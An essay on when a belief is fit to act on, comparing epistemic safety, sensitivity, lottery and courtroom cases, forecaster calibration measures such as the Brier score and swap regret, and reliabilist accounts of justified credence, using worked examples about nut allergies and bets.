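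The main versions differ over whether the belief must be true in all the close worlds where the person holds it, or only nearly all. In Sosa's version, a belief that p is safe if the person wouldn't believe p without p being true. He and Williamson allow no false belief in any close world. Pritchard allows a few, so long as they aren't in the very closest ones. *In defence of modest anti-luck epistemology* (Pritchard, 2012) bases this on an account of luck. If a sniper's bullet misses a man by inches, he is luckier than if it misses him by several feet, because less would have had to change for it to hit him. Similarly, the less would have to change for a belief to be false, the less safe it is.

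Safety is easy to confuse with sensitivity, an older condition that Robert Nozick defended in 1981. A belief is sensitive if the person wouldn't have held it had it been false. This looks like the contrapositive of Sosa's condition, but a conditional about what would have happened can be true when its contrapositive is false. In an example from David Lewis, Olga went to a party and Boris stayed away. Olga would still have gone if Boris had gone, but if Olga had stayed away, Boris would have gone.

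One of Sosa's cases shows how safety differs from sensitivity. Ernie drops a bag of rubbish down the chute in his block of flats and soon afterwards believes it is in the basement. The chute is well maintained and has never failed, so his belief is safe. But if the bag had snagged on the way down, he would still believe it had arrived, so his belief isn't sensitive. Since Ernie surely knows where his rubbish is, Pritchard takes the case as a reason to prefer safety to sensitivity as a condition on knowledge.

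A belief can also be sensitive without being safe. In a case from Alvin Goldman, Mary takes her temperature with an unreliable thermometer that happens to be right. In the nearest world where her temperature is different, her son distracts her and she forms no belief about it. Her belief is therefore sensitive but not safe, because she could easily have formed a false belief by using the thermometer.

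### A parachute that nearly fails

*Generative AI is untrustworthy* (Pritchard 2026) applies the idea to AI systems as sources of information and contrasts safety with reliability. Pritchard imagines a parachute that opens 99 per cent of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail whenever someone pulls the cord. It is statistically reliable, yet it could easily fail on every jump. Pritchard thinks nobody should trust it, because our judgments of risk mainly follow how easily the bad outcome could happen. He thinks this is also why parachutists carry a second chute.

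The example doesn't separate safety from probability as well as it seems to. A 1 per cent chance of death is far too high for someone who jumps for fun, whatever makes the parachute fail. A second chute also lowers that chance, to one in 10,000 if each chute fails independently one time in 100.

Suppose two parachutes have exactly the same known chance of failing, but only one of them nearly fails each time. A jumper seems to have no reason to pay extra for the one that doesn't. In real life, though, she wouldn't know the chances exactly. A parachute that fails three times in 100 will still get through a hundred jumps without a failure about one time in 20, so a perfect record over a hundred jumps isn't very reassuring. If the cord jammed for a moment on most of those jumps, she has good evidence that the next jump is more dangerous than she would think from the record alone.

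### The lottery and the newspaper

The difference between safety and probability is clearer in Pritchard's case of Lottie and Luttie, who each hold a losing ticket in a lottery with odds of a million to one. Lottie believes her ticket has lost because of the odds. Luttie doesn't know the odds, but she has read the result in a reliable newspaper. Most people would say that only Luttie knows she has lost, although the newspaper is more likely to misprint the result than either ticket was to win.

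Pritchard explains this by what would have to change for each of them to be wrong. For Lottie, a few coloured balls would have to fall differently. For Luttie, somebody at the newspaper would have to enter the wrong numbers, and then several careful copy-editors would all have to miss the mistake. So Luttie's belief is safe and Lottie's isn't. (Sensitivity gives the same verdict. If Lottie's ticket had won, the odds would have been just as long and she would still have believed that it had lost.)

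Suppose Nora has one ticket in a lottery with ten million tickets. The draw has taken place, and she believes her ticket lost, though she hasn't seen the result. She also believes her football team won, because she read it in a newspaper that gets one result in 100,000 wrong. Someone offers her a bet on each belief. She gains 1 unit if the belief is true and loses 1,000,000 if it is false. Her threshold is 1,000,000/1,000,001, so a bet is worth taking only if the chance of error is below about one in a million.

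| Nora's belief | Safe? | Chance of error | Expected value of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My ticket lost", from the odds | No | 1 in 10,000,000 | +0.9 |
| "My team won", from the newspaper | Yes | 1 in 100,000 | −9.0 |

Only the unsafe belief clears the threshold. If Nora acts on whichever belief is safe, she will take the bet with an expected loss and refuse the one with an expected gain.

Pritchard asks those who doubt that the odds are a poor basis for belief to imagine an acquaintance tearing up their lottery ticket because it is so unlikely to win. The doubters would be appalled and would say the acquaintance didn't know the ticket was a loser. But tearing up a ticket gives away a chance of a prize for nothing, so expected value explains this reaction, just as it explained what was wrong with selling a ticket for a cent.

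Williamson's argument in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that being safe means being at no risk, in the sense that the bad thing happens in no close world. If someone was shot, he wasn't safe from being shot. And if he was safe from being shot by X, by Y and by anybody else, he was safe from being shot. Neither inference would be valid if "safe" meant "at small risk", because people at small risk do get shot and small risks add up. Williamson also concludes that safety has no simple connection with probability.

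A person can combine any number of safe beliefs without losing safety, which is convenient for reasoning but a drawback for someone who has to place a bet. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, point out that on Williamson's view one can know p even though the chance that p is true is close to 0. They say it is then unclear what a person should do if her decision depends on p.

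Henning's more general reason for siding with probability is that nothing should count against relying on p unless it also counts against p being true. Nora already knows the odds, so learning that her ticket would have won if just a few balls had fallen differently gives her no further evidence that it did win. On Henning's condition, then, it can't be a reason to refuse the bet.

When someone knows the probabilities and has counted all the consequences, this seems right, and Nora should take the lottery bet and refuse the other. But people seldom have a figure like 1 in 100,000. They usually have to estimate how likely a source is to be wrong, and one way is to ask what would have had to go wrong for it to mislead them.

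### Statistical evidence in court

Courts often refuse to act on a high probability. In the gatecrasher case, 1,000 people attend a stadium event but only ten bought tickets. John was there, so on this evidence alone the probability that he got in without paying is 0.99. Hardly anyone thinks a court should convict him on that basis, but most people would accept a video recording that made his guilt no more probable.

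In another standard example, a bus causes harm, and a witness who is right about 70 per cent of the time says it belonged to the Blue Bus Company. A court may find against the company based on her testimony. If there is no witness and the only evidence is that the company owns 70 per cent of the buses in the area, a court typically won't.

Enoch and colleagues use sensitivity to explain the difference. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably have said so, but Blue Bus would still have owned 70 per cent of the local buses. If John had bought a ticket, the figures for the crowd would have been almost the same and the court would still have convicted him. Safety would be a poor way to draw this distinction, because a witness who is wrong three times in ten could easily have been wrong about this bus.

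They also discuss Martin Smith's idea that mistakes based on one kind of evidence need explaining, while mistakes based on the other do not. If the witness was wrong, we want an explanation, such as bad light. If we relied on the market share and were wrong, no explanation is needed, because we already knew that somebody else owned 30 per cent of the buses.

These proposals may explain why people distrust statistical evidence, but they don't show that courts should exclude it. Enoch and colleagues ask you to choose a legal system for your children to live under. System A convicts only on evidence that can give knowledge, and System B convicts fewer innocent people. They think choosing A would be a kind of fetishism. *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?* returns to this charge of "knowledge fetishism". Michael Pardo, by contrast, holds that legal proof aims at knowledge, as McBride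 (2017) reports in *Safety*. McBride offers a counterexample to the safety condition that Pardo's account uses.

Enoch and colleagues offer a different defence of the courts' practice, adapted from Chris Sanchirico's work on evidence about a defendant's character. A law against gatecrashing should give John a reason to buy a ticket. Suppose a ticket costs £20 and the fine is £500. If the court convicts everybody on the crowd figures, John will pay the fine whether or not he buys a ticket, so buying one wastes £20. If it convicts only people caught on camera climbing the fence, and the camera catches one gatecrasher in four, climbing the fence will cost him £125 on average, so he should buy the ticket.

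The incentive and sensitivity both depend on the fact that the court would not have punished John if he had paid. But the argument doesn't apply to every case. John might keep his ticket as proof, for example, and a bus company thinks about its drivers' hours rather than a single decision to break the law. Where the incentives don't matter, Enoch and colleagues see no practical reason to ignore good statistics. They also think it can be rational to avoid a deli's sandwiches because of its record. Ben could likewise order the soup because the kitchen often makes mistakes, without any evidence about his own plate.

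### Which method, and which situations are close

Whether a belief is safe depends on how one describes the method used to form it. Suppose you look at a pencil on your desk, then walk backwards with your eyes on it until it is a blur. If "looking at the pencil" is a single method throughout, even your initial belief that it is a pencil seems unsafe, because you could have used the same method from across the room and mistaken it for a pen. Williamson avoids this by describing methods very finely, so that looking from close up and looking from a distance are different methods.

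A description can also be too specific. "Asking the waiter on a morning when the almonds have run out" never leads to a false belief about the almonds, so the waiter's lucky answer would count as safe. Ben needs a description that leaves out the lucky circumstance he is trying to detect.

It is just as hard to say which worlds are close. If winning the lottery is a close possibility for Nora, her belief that she won't be able to afford a house this year is unsafe too, because a win would pay for one. Yet most people would say she knows this. *Safety, Skepticism, and Lotteries* (2012) argues that any version of safety that explains why people don't know their tickets will lose also leads to scepticism. *Inductive Knowledge And Lotteries* argues that Pritchard's solution fails and that other current versions face the same problem.

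Pritchard can reply that it matters how close the error is. Ernie may know that his rubbish is in the basement even if the bag fails to arrive in a few fairly close worlds. But if every bag nearly catches on a flaw in the shaft, Pritchard agrees that Ernie doesn't know. This reply fits our judgments about the chute, but it gives no way to measure closeness independently of such judgments. Williamson doesn't claim to have one, and says that which cases count as close depends partly on whether we would say that the person knows, so nobody should expect to settle who knows what by applying safety.

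Mathematical truths cause a different difficulty. If you toss a coin to decide whether to believe that 42 × 17 = 714 or that 32 ÷ 0.67 = 40, you might end up believing the first equation. That equation is true in every possible world, so you couldn't have believed it falsely, and your guess seems perfectly safe. Williamson and Pritchard answer that one must count every false belief the method could easily have produced, including beliefs in other propositions. The coin toss could easily have led you to believe the second equation, which is false. Sosa's original version doesn't allow this reply because it considers only the proposition you actually believe.

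A safe belief may not be knowledge. Pritchard imagines René, who predicts the weather by tossing a coin while a demon secretly makes the weather match his predictions. René's predictions can't be wrong, but his success has nothing to do with his ability. Pritchard concludes that knowledge requires both safety and ability.

### Whether one can know something unsafely

Juan Comesaña describes a guest on his way to Andy's Halloween party. Judy stands at a crossroads and tells everyone that the party is down the left road. Andy doesn't want Michael to come, so he has asked Judy to give Michael the same directions and then phone him. Andy will then move the party to a house down the right road. The guest seriously considers dressing up as Michael but decides against it at the last moment. Judy sends him left, and the party is there. He seems to know where the party is, although he could easily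 have believed the same thing on Judy's word and been wrong.

McBride replies that once the guest has decided against the disguise, there is no close world in which Judy mistakes him for Michael, so his belief is safe. If the guest had decided by tossing a coin, his belief would be unsafe, but McBride is then less inclined to say that the guest knows.

In a case from Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh, you are drinking pure water next to someone who has just won the lottery. If she had lost, she would have put a tasteless poison in your glass. Neta and Rohrbaugh think you know the water is pure, even though she nearly lost. Pritchard disagrees, because you couldn't have told the poisoned water from the pure. He suspects that people confuse this case with one in which someone happens to walk past two colleagues as they discuss budget cuts. The passer-by is lucky to overhear them, but hears them clearly,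 so it isn't luck that the resulting belief is true.

In *Knowledge Under Threat*, Bogardus thinks that both examples and a third by Christoph Kelp fail because they show only that the person was at risk just before forming the belief. He then offers his own counterexample. Fernando Broncano-Berrocal defended safety against it, and Bogardus and Marxen (2013), in *Yes, Safety is in Danger*, raised four objections to his defence. So it remains disputed whether all knowledge is safe.

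The person with the glass can decide what to do without resolving this question. If she learns that her neighbour would have poisoned the water after losing, she should find out who won before taking another sip. Once she is sure that her neighbour won, the danger she escaped is no reason to stop drinking.

### Changing one thing at a time

Ben can test the waiter's answer by imagining one small change at a time and asking whether the same method would then have misled him. He should first describe the method without assuming that anything went right, for example as "the waiter reads the recipe card". He can then trace the information back from the waiter to the card, the chef, the packets and the supplier, and imagine a single change at each stage. He can also compare the result with another method, such as having the chef read the packets.

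| Suppose that... | The waiter reads the card | The chef reads the packets |
|---|---|---|
| the recipe includes nuts and the card lists them | Ben gets a warning | Ben gets a warning |
| the chef adds ground almonds that aren't on the card | The answer misleads Ben | Ben gets a warning |
| the flour now contains nuts and the packet lists them | The answer misleads Ben | Ben gets a warning |
| the flour now contains nuts but the packet doesn't list them | The answer misleads Ben | The answer misleads Ben |

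The second change is small, since a chef might use almonds whenever the flour runs low. That is enough reason for Ben not to rely on the card, even if the waiter has never been wrong.

The test covers only the changes Ben thinks of, and counting the rows in which an answer would mislead him doesn't give him a probability. He still has to estimate how often each change happens. Suppose the chef reads the packets and finds no nuts, and the only remaining danger is a faulty label. If the chance of that is one in a million, eating is worth about 9.9 units more to Ben than the soup, so he can eat. If it is one in a thousand, eating is worth about 90 units less, so he should have the soup.

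## Checking whether confidence matches the record

Whether Ben can eat depends partly on how often labels are wrong, and he can't find that out by imagining small changes. He needs a record of how often similar claims have turned out to be true. If the waiter also says how confident he is each time, Ben can compare the waiter's confidence with the record.

Suppose a forecaster gives the same confidence p to n claims, and m of them are true. The forecaster is calibrated if m/n = p for every p he uses. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) writes the condition for a whole population of forecasts as E[y | p] = p. Here y is 1 if a claim is true and 0 if it is false, so the average of y among claims with confidence p is the share of them that are true.

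### Three forecasters

Suppose 75 of 100 dishes contain no nuts. For each dish, forecasters A, B and C each state their confidence that it has no nuts. Tess has a mild nut allergy. Compared with having the soup, she gains 1 unit by eating a dish without nuts and loses 4 by eating one with nuts, so her action threshold is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. She eats the dish whenever the forecaster's confidence is above 0.8.

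- A says 0.9 for 50 dishes, of which 45 have no nuts, and 0.6 for the other 50, of which 30 have no nuts. Tess eats the 50 dishes with 0.9 and earns 45 − 20 = 25.
- B says 0.75 for every dish. Tess always has the soup and earns 0.
- C says 0.9 for every dish. Tess eats all of them and ends up with 75 − 100 = −25.

A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but only A is useful to Tess. The Brier score measures this difference. It is the average of (y − p)² over all the claims, where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so lower scores are better. A confidence of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the claim is true and 0.81 if it is false.

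Forecasters minimize their expected Brier score by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes a claim has probability q and states p, the penalty they expect is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on p, and it is smallest when p = q. A scoring rule with this feature is called proper.

The Brier score has three components. The calibration score is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the share of true claims at that confidence. Resolution is the average squared gap between that share and the base rate, which is the share of all the claims that are true. It is high when a forecaster separates claims that are mostly true from claims that are mostly false. If the base rate is b, then

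Brier score = calibration score − resolution + b(1 − b).

The last term is the same for everyone who forecasts the same claims. Here it is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875.

| | Calibration score | Resolution | Brier score | Tess's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.165 | 25 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0 |
| C | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.21 | −25 |

Foster and Hart (2023) give a more extreme example, in which it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100 per cent before each wet day and 0 per cent before each dry one. Another says 50 per cent every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25.

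### Why calibrated confidence delivers what it promises

Calibration matters to Tess because she earns, on average, exactly what the forecasts lead her to expect if the forecaster is calibrated. The proof starts with the n claims to which the forecaster gives confidence p.

1. Acting on one of these claims has an expected value of pG − (1 − p)L if p is taken at face value, so acting on all of them promises n[pG − (1 − p)L].
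2. If m of the claims are true, acting on all of them in fact yields mG − (n − m)L.
3. For a calibrated forecaster m = pn, so the yield is pnG − (n − pn)L = n[pG − (1 − p)L], which is what step 1 promised.

The same holds at every level of confidence, so it holds for the total. A's stated confidence of 0.9 implies an expected gain of 0.5 units a dish, and Tess does earn 25 units from 50 dishes. No other rule that uses only the stated confidence would earn her more. Acting on the claims at a given level yields a positive total exactly when p is above L/(L + G), so she would earn less if she skipped a level above that threshold or added one below it.

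If the forecaster is overconfident, the total payoff implied by the stated confidence exceeds the actual payoff by n(p − m/n)(G + L). C's confidence implies a gain of 50 units for Tess, but she gets 100 × 0.15 × 5 = 75 fewer, a loss of 25. For a given amount of overconfidence, the gap grows with G + L. Ben's G and L add up to 100,010, so if a source's confidence is too high by only 0.001, he will get about 100 units a dish less than that confidence implies.

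*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) proves a more general result for decisions with many possible outcomes and options. Like the proof above, it assumes that the losses don't depend on further features of the case. If they do, Tess can end up with a net loss even though A is calibrated. Suppose her loss averages 4 across the menu but would be 10 for each of the five dishes that A wrongly gives 0.9. She would then end up with 45 − 50 = −5.

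### Bins and small records

Expected calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of claims that are true, with each confidence level weighted by how often the forecaster uses it. With T claims in total, it is the sum of (n/T)|p − m/n| over all levels. The error is 0 for A and B and 0.15 for C.

This measure works badly when forecasters use many different confidence levels. Suppose B gives each dish a different confidence between 0.749 and 0.751. Each level now contains a single claim, so the gap is about 0.25 for each of the 75 true claims and about 0.75 for each of the 25 false ones. B's expected calibration error rises from 0 to about 0.375, although Tess still has the soup every time. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar example to show that forecasts with a large calibration error can still serve every decision maker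 well.

The usual remedy is to group similar confidences into bins. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* describes a version with ten bins, each 0.1 wide. One plots the share of true claims in each bin against the bin's midpoint and checks how far the points are from the diagonal.

The error then depends on how the forecasts are binned. Suppose a fourth forecaster, D, swaps A's numbers, saying 0.6 where A says 0.9 and 0.9 where A says 0.6. Tess would lose 50 units by following D, but with a single bin D's error is 0, because D's average confidence of 0.75 matches the share of true claims. With a separate bin for each number, the error is 0.3.

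Using too few bins hides errors like D's, but using too many leaves so few claims in each that chance creates gaps. Bairaktari and colleagues work out a compromise for a version that rounds each confidence down to the edge of its bin. With k bins and T claims, rounding can change a confidence by up to 1/k, and chance adds an error of roughly √(k/T). These errors are equal when k is the cube root of T. For 1,000 claims, that means ten bins and an error on the order of 0.1, which could easily hide the difference between confidences of 0.75 and 0.8.

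Even the results in a single bin can be misleading. Suppose only 80 per cent of the claims to which A gives 0.9 were true in the long run, so that eating would only break even for Tess. A would still get 45 or more out of 50 right about one time in 20.

A forecaster with a bad record may still be useful. D has the worst Brier score of the four, 0.255, but if Tess reads D's 0.9 as 0.6 and D's 0.6 as 0.9, she has A's forecasts and earns 25. If she corrects C's 0.9 to 0.75, she has only B's forecasts and earns nothing. Such corrections remove calibration error but don't add resolution.

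### Why a good record doesn't license a single belief

Suppose 40 of the 50 dishes that A gives 0.9 are on the regular menu and contain no nuts. The other ten are daily specials, and five of them contain nuts. A is still calibrated, since 45 of the 50 claims are true. But Tess gains 40 units from the regular dishes and loses 15 on the specials. If she can tell which dishes are specials, she should have the soup instead of the specials, which raises her total from 25 units to 40.

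So if Tess is served a special and A's stated confidence is 0.9, A's calibration doesn't justify eating it. Only half of the claims about specials are true, so her expected loss from eating it is 1.5 units. This is consistent with the proof, which was about the average over all 50 dishes and considered only rules that depend on the stated confidence. Zhao and colleagues also warn that their own theorem guarantees nothing about individual decisions.

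Tess's evidence about the specials is what makes 0.9 the wrong probability for her to use. If she had no idea that specials were different, or couldn't tell which dishes were specials, 0.9 might still be right. The record for a broad group can also hide claims that are worth acting on. B's record gives Tess no reason to eat any of B's 100 dishes, but 40 of them are safe for her, and she could pick those out using A's confidence and the menu.

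### Forecasters who can't doubt their own calibration

Tess could ask A whether A is calibrated, but the answer may be weak evidence. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid proves that a coherent forecaster (one whose credences obey the laws of probability) must be certain of being calibrated in the long run.

Dawid imagines a weather forecaster who states the probability of rain for the next day and learns the outcome before making the next forecast. Someone picks a set of test days by any rule that uses only information available the day before, such as every day with a forecast near 30 per cent or every day after a wet one. The forecaster must assign probability 1 to the claim that, as the number of test days grows, the share of wet days among them will converge on his average forecast for those days.

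The reason is that he expects his forecasts to be neither too high nor too low on average. Let y be 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. His forecast is his expectation of y given everything he knows the day before, so he expects the difference between y and the forecast to be 0. He must therefore expect the errors to cancel out over time, whichever days the rule selects.

Dawid finds this result troubling because real forecasters are rarely perfectly calibrated, and no sensible person is certain that they are. Suppose that each day a forecaster states a temperature that he thinks the next day's maximum is as likely to be above as below, and the maximum is above it on 80 days out of 100. By his own forecasts, the chance of 80 or more such days was less than one in a billion. Yet he can't conclude that his forecasts are too low and raise them all, because a coherent forecaster has already taken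 the earlier results into account. Dawid says that anyone who wants to recalibrate such forecasts is incoherent.

Dawid advises treating one's credences like a computer program for medical diagnosis, using them while they seem to work and changing them when they clearly conflict with what happens. He admits that this is incoherent and may not improve the forecasts. Joseph Kadane, in a published comment, finds the theorem less worrying. He says that coherence is only internal consistency, so even someone who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day can be coherent. He adds that nobody could work out in advance how they would respond to every future discovery, as Dawid's forecaster has to, and that no finite run of results strictly contradicts a claim about the infinite long run.

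Kadane's points make the theorem less troubling, but they also confirm that coherence can't replace checking forecasts against a record. A forecaster's certainty that he is calibrated follows from his credences being consistent with each other, and consistent credences can still fail to match the weather.

### Calibration without understanding

A good record doesn't show that a forecaster understands the weather either. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) treats forecasting as a game against Nature, which chooses the sequence of events while the forecaster chooses a method. Nature wins if the forecaster can't randomise. For instance, it could make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50 per cent and keep it dry otherwise. Oakes (1985) had already shown that no deterministic method is calibrated on every possible sequence.

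Foster and Vohra prove that a forecaster who may randomise can bring stated probabilities and observed frequencies as close together as he likes, whatever the weather, without using any meteorology. One way is to keep a tally of past errors at each forecast level. Suppose it has rained too often after forecasts of 40 per cent and too seldom after forecasts of 50 per cent. The forecaster then picks between these two at random. If it rains, a forecast of 50 improves the record and a forecast of 40 worsens it, and if it stays dry the reverse is true. With suitable odds, the expected improvement and the expected damage cancel out in either case.

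The guarantee in the threshold proof still holds for such a forecaster, but it may be very weak, as it is for B. Foster and Hart, in *Calibeating*, therefore recommend judging expertise by the Brier score, because it also reflects how well a forecaster sorts the cases. They also give a method for calibrating any forecaster's numbers without losing the forecaster's expertise.

### Calibration for people who have to decide

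A lower, and so better, Brier score doesn't guarantee better decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues describe 100 events, of which 50 happen. One forecaster always says 0 or 1 and is right 80 times, for a Brier score of 0.2. Another always says 0.5 and scores 0.25. A gambler who has to bet on every event wins 0.9 or loses 0.1 when she bets that it will happen, and wins 0.1 or loses 0.9 when she bets that it won't. If she trusts the second forecaster, she always bets that the event will happen and earns 40, but if she trusts the first, she earns only 30.

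The better-scoring forecaster is badly calibrated, because only 80 per cent of the events it calls certain happen. Calibrated forecasts can't harm the gambler in this way. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that anyone whose payoffs lie between −1 and 1 loses in total at most four times the total calibration error by trusting the forecasts instead of always acting on the base rate.

But B's slightly uneven numbers showed that forecasts can be harmless without being calibrated. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore propose a measure called U-calibration. Any decision problem becomes a proper scoring rule if the penalty for a forecast is the negative of what a person gains by acting on it. A forecaster's U-calibration error is the most by which their total penalty exceeds that of someone who always states the base rate, under any proper scoring rule with bounded penalties. If this error is small relative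 to the number of forecasts, nobody loses much by trusting the forecasts, whatever their stakes. The best methods can keep it from growing faster than the square root of the number of forecasts, which is impossible for ordinary calibration error in the worst case. B's original forecasts have a U-calibration error of 0, which shows that a low error protects Tess from harm but doesn't guarantee her any gain.

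Zhao and colleagues study forecasts with more than two possible outcomes, such as which of several skin diseases a patient has. Full calibration would require checking every combination of probabilities the forecaster might state, and the data needed can grow exponentially with the number of diseases. A common shortcut checks only the confidence in the most likely answer. Zhao and colleagues show that this check is enough for someone choosing between giving that answer and saying "I don't know", but not for decisions in general. A doctor told that a patient has a 60 per cent chance of a harmless mole also needs to know how much of the other 40 per cent is melanoma rather than a rash.

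Their alternative, decision calibration, requires that, for a specified set of decision makers, the loss expected from the forecasts matches the actual loss. They show that this takes a feasible amount of data if everyone chooses among a limited number of options. Their correction also improved decisions on a set of skin images. However, *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) finds that decision calibration is computationally inefficient even with only two options.

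More recent work uses a stricter comparison than the base rate, called swap regret. Swap regret is how much more a person would have earned by consistently replacing one of her choices with another, for example by having the soup every time she ate the dish. Tess's swap regret from following C is 25. Forecasts are perfectly calibrated if and only if nobody who acts on them has any swap regret. In 2024, Hu and Wu proposed measuring miscalibration by the largest swap regret that anyone with bounded payoffs could have.

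Bairaktari and colleagues explain why nobody can estimate this quantity from a sample. If a forecaster never states exactly the same confidence twice, someone looking back can choose a better response to each forecast separately, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster looks bad. In 2025, Rossellini and colleagues avoided the problem by counting only some of the possible swaps. Bairaktari and colleagues instead change how people use the forecasts, roughly by having them round each confidence before acting on it. They prove that their own measure then limits everyone's swap regret and can be estimated from close to the smallest possible sample. If Tess rounds 0.81 to 0.8 and has the soup, she gives up an expected gain of only 0.05.

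The prospects are worse for forecasts of many quantities at once. *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (2026) cites proofs from 2025 that the number of rounds needed for calibration can grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. For yes-or-no events, Hu and Wu found a way to keep everyone's swap regret low, however many options people have. According to *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret* (2026), a strong enough result of this kind for many quantities would mean a breakthrough on calibration itself.

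### Whether a calibrated credence is a justified one

Some philosophers use calibration to explain what makes a credence justified. In *What is justified credence?*, Pettigrew (2018) imagines Aafira and Halim, who are both 90 per cent confident that tomorrow will be sunny. Aafira has noticed that about nine in ten days like today were followed by sun, while Halim just likes the sun. Only Aafira seems justified, although their credences are the same.

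Reliabilists think a belief is justified if the process behind it tends to produce true beliefs. This test doesn't apply directly to credences, because a credence of 0.9 is neither true nor false. *Reliability for Degrees of Belief* (Dunn 2014) proposes judging the process by its calibration instead. In Pettigrew's summary, we take all the credences the process produces in the actual world and in nearby possible ones, and check whether 90 per cent of the propositions given 0.9 are true, and likewise for every other level. Dunn claims only that good calibration makes a process reliable, and suspects that justification may require more.

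In *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence*, Tang ties justification to a person's grounds, so a credence of 0.9 that it will be sunny is justified if the objective probability of sun, given that the person has those grounds, is about 0.9. Tang also requires the credence to match the probability given any fuller grounds the person has, to rule out credences based on only part of the person's evidence. Suppose half the balls in an urn are white, and you draw ball 73 and see that it is white. A credence of 0.5 that ball 73 is white matches the probability given only its number, but it is obviously the wrong credence for you, because you have seen the ball's color. Haicheng Zhao (2022), in *Reliability, Accessibility, and Justified Credence*, objects that Tang's account doesn't properly explain how justification comes in degrees.

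Pettigrew argues that Dunn's and Tang's accounts, suitably adjusted, count the same credences as justified. He objects that neither explains why anyone should want such credences. Calibration by itself is too easy. Anyone who considers every proposition alongside its negation can be perfectly calibrated by giving 0.5 to everything. Someone who gives 0.99 to a single truth and 0.01 to its negation isn't perfectly calibrated, although her credences are much more accurate.

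Pettigrew's solution is to count a credence as justified if no other credence has a noticeably higher expected accuracy, given the person's grounds. With a proper scoring rule like the Brier score, the credence with the highest expected accuracy is the objective probability, so he arrives at the same credences as Dunn and Tang with a reason for valuing them. Tess has a more practical reason to value calibration, because it ensures that she earns what she expects to. But this reason applies to a whole series of choices, whereas a theory of justification has to assess a single credence.

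In *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, Beddor (2026) objects that all three accounts let a person's credences be fully justified even if they violate the laws of probability. He measures the reliability of a credence by its average accuracy across relevantly similar situations. If there are only two such situations, one rainy and one sunny, a credence of 0.9 in rain scores 0.59 out of 1, a credence of 0.2 scores 0.66, and a credence of 0.5 scores highest, at 0.75. The most reliable credence always equals the share of the situations in which the proposition is true, so the most reliable set of credences obeys the laws of probability. Beddor allows that people who can't manage this may still be justified.

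### Which record to use

All these accounts need a way to decide which cases are similar enough to count. Statisticians call the chosen set the reference class. Reliabilists face a closely related difficulty, the generality problem, because whether a method counts as reliable depends on how one describes it. Judgments of safety depend on the description too. Conee and Feldman (1998) illustrate the problem with Smith, who sees a maple tree near the house by a process that seems reliable but is hard to identify.

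Following Juan Comesaña, Pettigrew defines the process by the ground on which the person actually bases the credence. This gives a definite answer only once someone decides how finely to describe the ground. The relevant share of true claims is 0.9 if Tess's ground is "A said 0.9", but 0.5 if it is "A said 0.9 about a special". The finest description, which fits only one dish, gives a share of 1 or 0 depending on whether that dish contains nuts, which is what Tess wanted to find out.

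Dawid doubts that anyone could pick out days that are identical in all relevant respects, or that different forecasters would agree on them. Tess needs only a group narrow enough to leave out irrelevant cases and large enough for its record to be informative. If 90 per cent of specials were free of nuts, she would find nuts in five or more of ten specials less than twice in 1,000 times, so she has good reason to treat specials separately. That reasoning works best if she chose the group beforehand, for example because the chef improvises the specials. If she had searched through dozens of groups for one with a bad record, she could well have found one by chance.

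No group of answers is likely to be large enough for Ben. A perfect record can be luck, as with the parachute. A source with an error rate of one in 10,000, roughly the most Ben can accept, would still have about a 5 per cent chance of answering 30,000 questions without a mistake, and no waiter has a record that long, let alone one for dishes like Ben's.

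## Why no single property suffices, and how to combine the checks

No waiter has a long enough record to settle Ben's question, and none of the other properties can settle it alone. The table compares nine beliefs by whether they are true, justified, safe and known, whether they come from a calibrated source, and whether their probability is above the action threshold. A dash means nobody stated a confidence.

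| Belief and choice | True | Justified | Safe | Known | Calibrated source | Above threshold | Usual verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben dreams that the dish has no nuts, and it has none | Yes | No | No | No | – | No | Wrong to eat |
| Ben has excellent evidence of no nuts, but the flour is mislabelled | No | Yes | No | No | – | Yes | Right to eat |
| The surgeon remembers which kidney to remove | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | No | Wrong to operate before checking |
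| Nora reads that her team won, and bets on it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | No | Wrong to bet |
| Nora infers from the odds that her ticket lost, and bets on it | Yes | Disputed | No | No | Yes | Yes | Right to bet |
| Forecaster A gives 0.9 to a daily special that has no nuts | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No | Wrong for Tess to eat |
| Forecaster D gives 0.6 to a dish without nuts, and Tess knows that D's 0.6 means 0.9 | Yes | Disputed | No | No | No | Yes | Right for Tess to eat |
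| A woman vaguely remembers that the match has started | Yes | No | No | No | – | Yes | Right to turn on the television |
| An owner sells a $2 ticket for $5 because "it will lose" | Yes | Disputed | No | No | Yes | Yes | Right to sell, but for a bad reason |

Each of the first five properties is present in some case where acting is wrong and missing in some case where acting is right. The threshold, by definition, matches the verdict on the act in every row. But the owner who sells the ticket meets the threshold and still has a bad reason. Filling in the threshold column also requires estimating a probability first, which usually means looking at grounds or records.

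The argument that no single property is enough has three premises:

1. A property is enough to make a belief fit to act on only if it is proper to act on every belief that has it.
2. It is not proper to act on every belief that is true (the dream), justified or known (the surgeon), safe (the newspaper) or from a calibrated source (the special).
3. A probability above the threshold makes the act right, but it doesn't make the proposition a proper reason (the ticket sale).

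It follows that none of the six is enough by itself.

### Whether one norm could still explain the cases

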